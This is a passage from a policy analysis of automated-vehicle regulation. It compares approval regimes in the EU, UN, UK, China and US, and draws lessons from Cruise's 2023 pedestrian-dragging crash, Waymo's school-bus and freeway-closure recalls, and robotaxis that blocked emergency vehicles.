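| Evidence due beforehand | Audited management system, test results, safety case | Safety concept, scenarios, test results, management system | Evidence that the car travels safely and legally by itself | None on how it drives | Test mileage and a permit application at each stage |
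| Who checks it | Approval authority or its testing body | Approval authority or its testing body | Minister, advised by government agencies | Regulator, after sale | Department of Motor Vehicles |
| Authority's own tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, of named driving skills | Of cars already on the market | Relies mainly on the company's tests |
| Learned components and training data | No special requirements yet | General entry on how the system's logic is determined | Draft rule that human driving data used as evidence be representative | None | Part of the general safety argument |
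| What must be recorded | Safety-related driving data | Event data and reports on use | Detailed rules to come | Crash reports to the regulator | At least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision |
| When a change needs approval | Thresholds under discussion | When it affects essential design; the authority decides | Detailed rules to come | No approval needed | Mainly when the car's permitted conditions change |

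China's representative told the UN forum in January that the country's national rules build on the draft of GTR 26 and add more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026), so much of the first column applies there too. China's mandatory standard for automated-driving data recorders took effect at the start of 2026. China is also stricter about software. Since 2022, its industry ministry has had to approve any over-the-air update that affects automated driving at Level 3 or above.

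Britain requires authorisation in addition to ordinary vehicle approval. The minister must be satisfied with both the car and the company that will be responsible for it, which is an advantage over regimes that examine only the product.

The American federal regulator, NHTSA, has no comparable approval step. Its standards cover equipment such as brakes and do not explicitly address fully driverless systems, as *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) points out. A company that meets those standards can sell a car without federal permission, even if nobody outside the company has examined its driving software. NHTSA learns how the cars drive mainly from the crash reports it orders companies to file, which it calls a primary source of information about potential defects. These reports would not include near misses, such as a car passing within a few centimetres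 of a pram.

This could change. In July 2026 NHTSA began a year of consultation on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, management systems and behavioural competencies. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace many state rules. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the United States is expected to start a process for adopting GTR 26 and to explain in writing if it cannot adopt it. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not write the text into its own law.

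For now, the states decide who may operate automated vehicles. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering the vehicles to the public. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issued new rules in April 2026. The drafts of those rules, published in 2025, set a minimum of 50,000 test miles per stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles.

That minimum filters out only very bad systems. By the formula used earlier for deaths, driving 50,000 miles without a crash rules out crash rates above one per 16,700 miles, about 20 times the human rate in the Michigan studies. Autoware, which crashed once every 332 miles in simulation, would crash about 150 times over that distance. A system that crashed five times as often as people would most likely have no crashes.

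California's notices of noncompliance cover driving after deployment. A traffic ticket has to be issued to a driver, so police used to have no simple way to respond when they saw an empty car make an illegal turn. Since July 2026, an officer can send the manufacturer a notice describing the offence, and the manufacturer has to pass it on to the department. The notice itself carries no fine, but it gives the department a public official's record of bad driving that hurt nobody, which the department can consider when a company asks to expand. However, an officer has to be there to see the offence, and few officers routinely watch crossings.

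### Learned components and new versions

Regulation 185 has no special requirements for end-to-end models, and in October 2026 Japan presented a plan to consider whether the regulation needs them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the paper, Japan sees benefits in these systems because they respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on expensive maps. It is concerned that outsiders can see little of how the systems decide, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. The group that will consider this has until January 2029 to deliver technology-neutral proposals. The neutrality condition could make it difficult to write a rule aimed at end-to-end models, but a rule could still require every developer to show what its car responds to.

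The Netherlands has proposed auditing how manufacturers manage AI. Each manufacturer would run an AI management system covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. Authorities would not need special tests for AI, and manufacturers would not need new approval for each new version of a model.

In the case of the retraining that reduced needless braking near a bus stop, a good auditor would ask how the company checks new versions for side effects, and might discover that it never compares how the old and new versions treat people standing at the kerb. But auditors look at a sample of a company's work, perhaps once a year, and a company can follow a sound process and still release a worse car. The Dutch plan is therefore sensible as an addition to testing, but not as a replacement for it.

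It is hard to tell whether that retraining would need fresh approval in Europe. The original EU regulation treats two vehicles as the same type if they do not differ in essential aspects, such as "the system characteristics and design" of the driving system. The retrained car has the same sensors, network structure and streets to drive on, and only the weights have changed, so a manufacturer could plausibly call it the same design. The regulation also provides for an identification number for software that matters to the approval, but the manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change matters, because under the EU's general approval law it must report changes to its file before the authority can decide what to do about them. The UN group has listed thresholds for updates as work for its second phase.

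A threshold based on behaviour would suit learned systems better than one based on design. An authority could base it on the replay of recorded situations suggested earlier. To give illustrative numbers, the developer could be required to report a release if the car yields more than half a second later than before in any 20 of 20,000 approaches to pedestrians. The bus-stop update would probably exceed such a limit even though no engineer had changed the design. Most minor releases would not, so the authority could concentrate on the few that changed how the car behaves around people.

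Approval is also more complicated when one company writes the software and another builds the car. A paper from Britain's transport department and its Vehicle Certification Agency considers approving the driving system as a separate unit, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. Authorities would then not have to assess the same software again for every model of car. The paper also warns that one company might withhold information from the other and that legal responsibility could become unclear. The comparison with tyres is also poor, because a driving system that yields in time in a small hatchback may not do so in a van with longer stopping distances and higher cameras.

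### What cities, operators and insurers can add

Approval makes a car legal to sell or use, but it does not oblige a city to welcome the car, a bus company to buy it or an insurer to cover it, and each can attach conditions.

Cities' powers differ widely. In August 2023, California's utilities commission let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid services in San Francisco over the city's objections, because the state makes that decision. Local government has more power under Britain's 2024 Act, which requires a permit for a pilot service that resembles a taxi and lets the minister grant one only with the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. The EU regulation lets member states regulate how automated vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport, and German law requires a state authority to approve the operating area.

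A city that can refuse permission can demand things that approval authorities rarely consider. It might make permission depend on how long wheelchair users wait for a ride, or require the company to keep its cars off a street while children are leaving school. It can also insist that the fire service have a phone number that a person answers. California now has a similar state rule, which gives a company two minutes to direct its fleet away from an area after emergency officials send a message.

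A bus company that hires driverless shuttles can ask for more still, because it is a customer. Its contract could include:

- the list of assumptions in the safety case that the operator has to keep true, such as how often it must change the tyres;
- notice of each new version, with the results of replaying it on the operator's own routes;
- the right to withdraw the shuttles without a penalty if they exceed an agreed number of hard stops or near misses;
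- access to the recorder's data after any complaint, whether or not there was a crash.

The last item matters most to the woman with the pram. Her complaint will usually go to the operator, whose name is on the shuttle. Without the data, the operator can only pass on what the developer tells it, which leaves it badly placed to answer for a near miss at its own stop. Getting these terms depends on bargaining power, however. A large city's transport authority may get them, but a small town with only one willing supplier probably will not.

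Insurers need the same data, because a British insurer that has paid an injured person can recover the money only with evidence of what the car did. It can make access to the recorder a condition of cover, charge more for a system with a weak record, or limit cover to certain streets. Before deployment, though, an insurer has no more crash data than the authority does, and its price for a new system is partly a guess. California requires companies to show that they can pay $5 million in damages but lets them insure themselves, so a rich developer may never have to persuade an insurer.

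Insurers care about claims, so their demands will make cars safer in ways that save money. This covers much of responsible driving but leaves out consideration for others, because a car that frightens people off crossings without touching them produces no claims.

### What trade secrecy keeps back

Developers usually treat the network's weights, the training data and the detailed safety case as trade secrets. In January 2022, Waymo sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles to stop it from releasing parts of the permit application Waymo had submitted, including how the company handles certain emergencies. A third party had requested the information under the state's public records law. A judge granted Waymo an injunction the following month.

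The case shows that withholding information from an authority is a different problem from withholding it from the public. An authority can normally promise confidentiality, so it has little reason to accept a refusal. If it needs to know whether the car slows for children or for green railings, its own assessor can run the network on the developer's premises without taking a copy. An operator or a city can sign a confidentiality agreement, but a developer may still refuse to reveal its system's weaknesses to a customer that also buys from its rivals.

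Members of the public get the least information, though they have a strong claim to some of it. Rivals could gain from seeing training data or code, but they would gain very little from learning that version 12 is allowed to detect a pedestrian late in at most one approach in 1,000. Publishing that limit would show people crossing the road what risk the company and the authority had accepted on their behalf. An authority could require companies to publish such targets, along with the assessor's main findings, as a condition of approval. It is harder to judge whether emergency information should be secret. Instructions for disabling a car could help a thief, but firefighters need them, and residents can reasonably ask what the cars will do in a power cut.

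### Pass marks or safety arguments

The UN texts rely on audits, safety cases and monitoring, but some governments and campaigners would like firmer tests. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "performance". AAMVA (2026), the association of American officials who license drivers and register vehicles, supports the draft GTR because it focuses on performance-based rather than prescriptive requirements. But a fixed pass mark can also be performance-based. For example, a rule that a car must stop within 30 metres sets a required level of performance and leaves the brake design to the manufacturer. GTR 26 avoids both design rules and numerical pass marks, and the dispute is about whether it should include the pass marks.

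UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, sets a pass mark by requiring the car to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in full view at up to 5 km/h. Any competent laboratory can run the test and get the same result, a small country's authority can apply it as well as a large one's, and a manufacturer cannot dispute a failure. However, the test does not cover a pedestrian standing half turned at the kerb or a child running out at 10 km/h.

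American law leans towards pass marks for another reason. Federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, as Sidley notes, which suits a system where manufacturers certify their own cars. A manufacturer can certify that a car stops within 30 metres, but under a standard such as "free from unreasonable risk" it would be certifying its own opinion.

The main argument for safety cases is that fixed tests cannot cover every situation a car may meet on the street, and a long list of them would encourage developers to train for the tests. A pass mark that is demanding in 2027 may also be trivial by 2032, and changing a UN regulation takes years. A safety case has to address the particular car, the streets it will drive on and its weaknesses, including ones that regulators did not know about.

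These points are right about a regime of pass marks alone, which hardly anyone now proposes, but they are weaker against a short list of minimum tests alongside the safety case. The main difficulty with safety cases is that their strictness depends on who reads them. One authority might send back the argument for version 12, with its 40 approaches to people with prams, while another approved it. Under mutual recognition, a manufacturer would have good reason to apply to the second. A few compulsory tests would set a minimum standard that did not depend on the authority's skill or its wish to attract business.

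Such a list could cover skills that every car needs on ordinary streets, including yielding at a crossing, giving a cyclist enough room and moving aside for a fire engine. Each pass mark would have to require a safety margin as well as no collisions, since Autoware avoided every crash in one scenario while often driving aggressively. The authority could vary the exact cases to discourage developers from tuning cars to the test. Passing would only qualify a car to have its safety case considered.

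*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not "the definitive validation" of the technology. Who can add pass marks to these rules depends on the treaty. Countries that use GTR 26 as a template can adopt stricter rules, so China or Canada could require tests with pass marks on their own. A country that applies Regulation 185 must accept cars that another member has approved, so only the UN group can add pass marks for those cars.

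## When approved systems drive unacceptably

Cruise and Waymo both held California permits for driverless taxis when their cars drove in ways that few people would defend. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. Since 2025, Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses in Texas and Georgia and into closed freeway lanes in Arizona and California. Robotaxis have also blocked fire engines and ambulances without hitting anyone. Both companies had earlier evidence that their cars drove safely, so these cases help show what such evidence can leave out.

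### The Cruise crash of October 2023

In August 2023, California's utilities commission let Cruise charge the public for driverless rides. A week later, one of its cars drove through a green light into the path of a fire engine that had its lights and siren on, and a passenger was hurt. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded by limiting how many cars Cruise could run, and Cruise kept expanding within that limit.

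On the evening of 2 October, an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, reconstructs what followed, mostly from an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned:

1. The light turned green and both cars set off. A woman then started across the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. The Cruise car predicted that she would be out of its lane in time, and accelerated from 5.5 to about 13.5 mph while she was walking in front of it.
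2. Oncoming traffic made her stop in the next lane. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, and she ended up in the Cruise car's lane.
3. The Cruise car had lost track of her. It took about half a second to order hard braking, and hit her at 18.6 mph, 0.78 seconds after she entered its lane.
4. It stopped with her underneath. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which its programming was to pull out of the traffic lane. It set off again within about a twentieth of a second.
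5. It dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, until it detected a wheel slipping and stopped with a rear tyre on her legs.

She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled, and police had not caught him or her when Koopman wrote.

The first impact and the dragging should be judged separately. Once the woman was in the car's lane, even a good driver had little chance of avoiding her. The model driver in UN Regulation 157 needs 1.15 seconds before the brakes begin to act, so by that benchmark the impact was unpreventable. But the benchmark starts too late, because it leaves out how the car was driven before she entered its lane. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, apparently whatever the signal shows, and both cars sped up. A careful driver would have slowed down and had more time to react.

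That excuse does not apply to the dragging. The outside investigators said that nobody would expect a human driver to make this mistake. One of the car's side cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them. The car requested guidance from its remote staff in Arizona, then moved without waiting for an answer. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the car to pull over so quickly because of public complaints about robotaxis blocking traffic. If so, a change made to satisfy one group endangered someone else, much as the retraining near the bus stop did.

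According to Koopman and Widen, Cruise publicly argued that its cars were safe mainly by comparing them with human drivers. That comparison provides very little information about what a car does after hitting someone. Cruise staff called the crash scenario an "insane hypothetical", but Koopman considers it quite foreseeable that one car will knock a pedestrian into the path of another. Without imagining the whole sequence, testers could have checked how the car behaved after a collision by leaving a dummy partly under it. Cruise could also have required its cars to stay still after any impact that might involve a person until someone had looked at the camera images.

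### What Cruise left out

By 3:45 the next morning, at least 100 Cruise employees had received internal messages about the dragging. Later that day, the company showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging began. Government officials got the full video, but Cruise did not mention the dragging and let the video "speak for itself". State and federal officials apparently missed it, possibly because of a poor internet connection, and Cruise staff felt they had "dodged a bullet". The city's emergency responders noticed the dragging and asked about it, but the city had no power over robotaxis. Cruise's first two crash reports to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, also omitted the dragging.

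Cruise kept its cars on the road, citing its overall safety record. The DMV eventually realised what had happened, demanded the full video and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Koopman thinks the DMV was arguably reacting more to having been misled than to the crash.

After the crash, Cruise stopped driving on public roads for months and cut 24% of its workforce. Many of its leaders, including the chief executive, lost their jobs. The woman was reportedly due to receive between $8 million and $12 million. A paper from the California State Assembly records that Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. The company was held accountable for the crash, but only after the DMV had worked out on its own what to ask about.

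### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars usually stopped, but some then drove on while the arm was still out.

Waymo gives the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the road. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

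| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the August release widely |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo traces to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all 3,067 affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo passes a bus in Austin while pupils are boarding |
| 23 January | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opens its own investigation |
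| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

The violations continued after the fix. Austin's school district had recorded 19 by the time it wrote to Waymo, according to The Robot Report, including five after the company had assured the district that updates would solve the problem. In one of the 19, a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district's count had reached 23 by late January.

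NHTSA found that "a majority" of the incidents it identified came after 17 November 2025, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total remains undisclosed. A majority does not show that the fix was useless, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer catches it.

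The January case also had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes how the car stopped and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the software's priorities would not have prevented this. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards, so some may predate the August release. Waymo probably had several school-bus problems and fixed one of them.

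A test of the August release could have caught the original fault, but it would have had to be large. Waymo's chief safety officer has said that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If that means 2,000, they had about 14,000 in the seven weeks that produced 12 citations related to the fault, or about one citation for every 1,200 encounters. The real rate of violations was probably higher, since many go unrecorded. At the citation rate, a track test with 100 staged bus stops would have missed the fault about 92% of the time. Running the old and new software through 20,000 recorded encounters would have produced about 17 cases to examine. Each replay would have had to continue until the bus pulled in its stop arm, because a test that ended when the car stopped would have missed the fault.

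Waymo answered to the federal regulator, but it also owed Austin's school district an answer. The district asked it to keep its cars off the road on school-day mornings and afternoons. Waymo said its software fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It also maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, as Lung and Carlson report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026). This may well be true, since five other vehicles passed the same bus in January. But it does not address the district's request for a limited precaution while the company found out what was wrong.

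Near a school in Santa Monica that month, a child ran out from behind a double-parked car, and a Waymo braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. She had minor injuries. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That is a strong result for the car's reactions, but the benchmark assumes the human driver was also going 17 mph. NHTSA is also examining how the cars are meant to drive near schools at drop-off time, when a careful driver might already have been going more slowly.

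### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. Baron writes in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that a Waymo engineering director told reporters construction and police activity can be different on freeways. The company therefore knew about the hazard before it launched.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had put some operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, told CBS News that his car sped up with construction signs, lights and police ahead (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

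Waymo took its cars off the freeways again and recalled 3,871 of them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the cars put too much weight on avoiding other freeway dangers, or they did not recognise the construction zone. In the first case, a car might recognise the cones but swerve between them to avoid a lorry, so its priorities need to change. The second case requires better perception. Waymo changed both the priorities and the perception, and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, nine days after it started installing the update. The public explanation does not state how much each fault contributed.

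Regulators were still widening Waymo's permissions that summer. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that the DMV approved a larger operating area and a new type of vehicle, and that the commission accepted the accompanying passenger safety plan. That plan would not necessarily cover road workers.

The incursions resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding traffic back on Interstate 280 and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

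On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the new incidents had followed both an earlier restriction and the corrective work after May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), then stopped driverless freeway rides in every state. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. On 19 November it filed a recall, which covers 4,488 cars according to Rivers. At the end of the month, the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

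Waymo filed a second recall the same day, over how its cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the 8 May crash that led to it. A car stopped at an officer's signal, lost sight of the officer when other traffic came between them, then moved off and hit a vehicle. The Cruise car had made a similar mistake when it acted as if the woman it could no longer track had gone. Waymo finished installing the fix six months after the crash.

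Testers could have found at least some of the construction failures earlier. Road closures are common, highway authorities plan most of them in advance, and a track can reproduce the cones and signs. Testing a closure combined with another hazard that pushes the car towards the cones is harder, because there are so many combinations. But after May, Waymo had 13 real incursions to build tests from. If the repaired software passed tests based on them, the autumn incidents show that the tests were too narrow.

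### Blocking emergency crews

A robotaxi can cause harm by standing still. *When Stopping Fails*, a survey by Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), collects cases from several cities. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin in 2026, a driverless car stopped in the road near a shooting that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. It obstructed an ambulance until emergency workers steered it away by hand.

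Some people may bear more of this risk than others. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with some of the country's heaviest demand for emergency services.

In many of these cases the car did roughly what its designers intended. The safe stop expected of a Level 4 car, called a "minimal risk condition", makes sense if the main danger is that the car will hit something. But Tandon and colleagues point out that it relies on the surrounding traffic being able to adapt, and an ambulance in a narrow street may have no other way through. A developer who counts every controlled stop as a success in testing would therefore pass a car that blocks ambulances. A better test would measure how long the car takes to clear the road when a uniformed actor standing in front of it tells it to move.

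San Francisco's case was unusual because the utilities commission had evidence of the problem before it decided. Emergency responders had made dozens of complaints by August 2023, when the commission voted to let the services expand anyway.

Besides its two-minute rule for clearing an area, California now requires companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Sierra Daily News reports that a company whose cars enter a closed area may have its permit restricted or suspended. These powers are useful, but two minutes, or even 30 seconds, is a long delay for an ambulance that is already stuck.

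### Five kinds of failure

These failures had different causes, and assessment before deployment is much better at finding some of them than others.

| Kind of failure | Example | Can assessment find it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing requirement:** nobody specified the right behaviour | The Cruise car did not have to wait for a human check after hitting someone | Yes, if reviewers consult people who know the hazard |
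| **Untested situation:** the car met something the tests left out | Traffic hid the officer who had told the car to stop | Partly, because situations are endless |
| **Wrong pass criterion:** the test counted bad driving as success | A controlled stop that blocks an ambulance | Yes, and often cheaply |
| **Change introduced by an update:** new software altered old behaviour | Waymo's cars began to drive on past school buses | Only if someone repeats the assessment for each release |
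| **Failure of candour:** the company withheld what it knew | Cruise did not tell regulators about the dragging | Hardly at all |

Several cases belong in more than one row. The Cruise crash involved a missing requirement, an untested situation and a failure of candour. The first freeway incursions look like untested situations, but they recurred after the June repair, which suggests that the criterion for declaring it successful was also wrong. Waymo's flooded-road recall is a clearer case of a missing or mistaken requirement, because NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected potentially impassable water on faster roads and slowed but did not stop.

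The remote assistant's wrong answer about the school bus is hard to classify. Assessors can test remote staff as well as software, for instance by showing them several hundred recorded scenes and counting their mistakes, but they have to treat the staff as part of the driving system.

Missing requirements and wrong criteria are the easiest problems to find because finding them takes little driving. A firefighter who read a developer's list of tests could have asked what happens when the car stops in front of a fire station. Asking only helps if the authority acts on the answer, and San Francisco's firefighters could not make the commission act.

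A company's candour is the hardest quality to assess before deployment. An authority can ask an applicant how it reported earlier incidents and who decides what to tell regulators, but a company may be honest in its application and evasive after a serious crash, so it is safer to depend less on its honesty. If the DMV had automatically received the complete recording, along with the car's speed and position, it would not have had to spot the dragging during a video call.

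### Approved too early, or accountability at work?

One reading of these cases is that authorities let the cars onto the road before they were ready. Pupils and road workers, who had not agreed to take part in a test, then discovered the faults by being near the cars. Some of the hazards were already known, since Waymo had singled out construction zones and San Francisco's fire department had complained for months.

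These cases can also be read as evidence that the system worked. Waymo identified its school-bus fault, corrected it in every affected car within eight weeks of the first known event, and published an explanation. No authority could correct every careless human driver that way, because a fine for passing a school bus may change the habits of only one driver. Cruise lost its permits and its leaders, while the Nissan's driver disappeared. Waymo also has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, and neither the closed-lane incidents nor the school-bus fault led to a reported collision.

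This second argument is strong, but a software release can spread a fault as quickly as a repair. The August release put the same fault in thousands of cars within a few weeks. A recall also holds a company to account only if someone checks that it worked. Waymo judged its own repairs to the school-bus and freeway faults, and violations occurred after both. It filed the school-bus recall more than three weeks after it had finished installing the fix, so the filing did not change how the cars drove.

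The Cruise case best supports the view that approval came too early. After one of its cars failed to yield to a fire engine, Cruise could have put people back behind the wheel, and the DMV could have required it. A person at the wheel would very probably have prevented the dragging. The school-bus case shows that Waymo's August release went out too soon, and that the company should have complied with the district's request until it understood the later violations. It does not show that Waymo should never have operated in Austin.

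Waymo's original freeway launch is open to argument, since some closures are hard to anticipate, but its return in June is harder to defend. Waymo had already seen one set of restrictions and remedies fail between April and May, and people working on foot in a closed lane have almost no protection from a car travelling at speed. California now rightly requires the company to provide evidence before the cars return to freeways.

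It has not said publicly how much evidence will be enough. By the formula used earlier for deaths, 300 varied closures without an incursion would show, at 95% confidence, that the cars enter fewer than about one in 100. If the fleet met 1,000 closures a week, that could still mean up to ten incursions a week. Lowering that limit to one a week would take 3,000 closures without an incursion, all on the same software version. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, so it can collect that evidence while they are there to brake.
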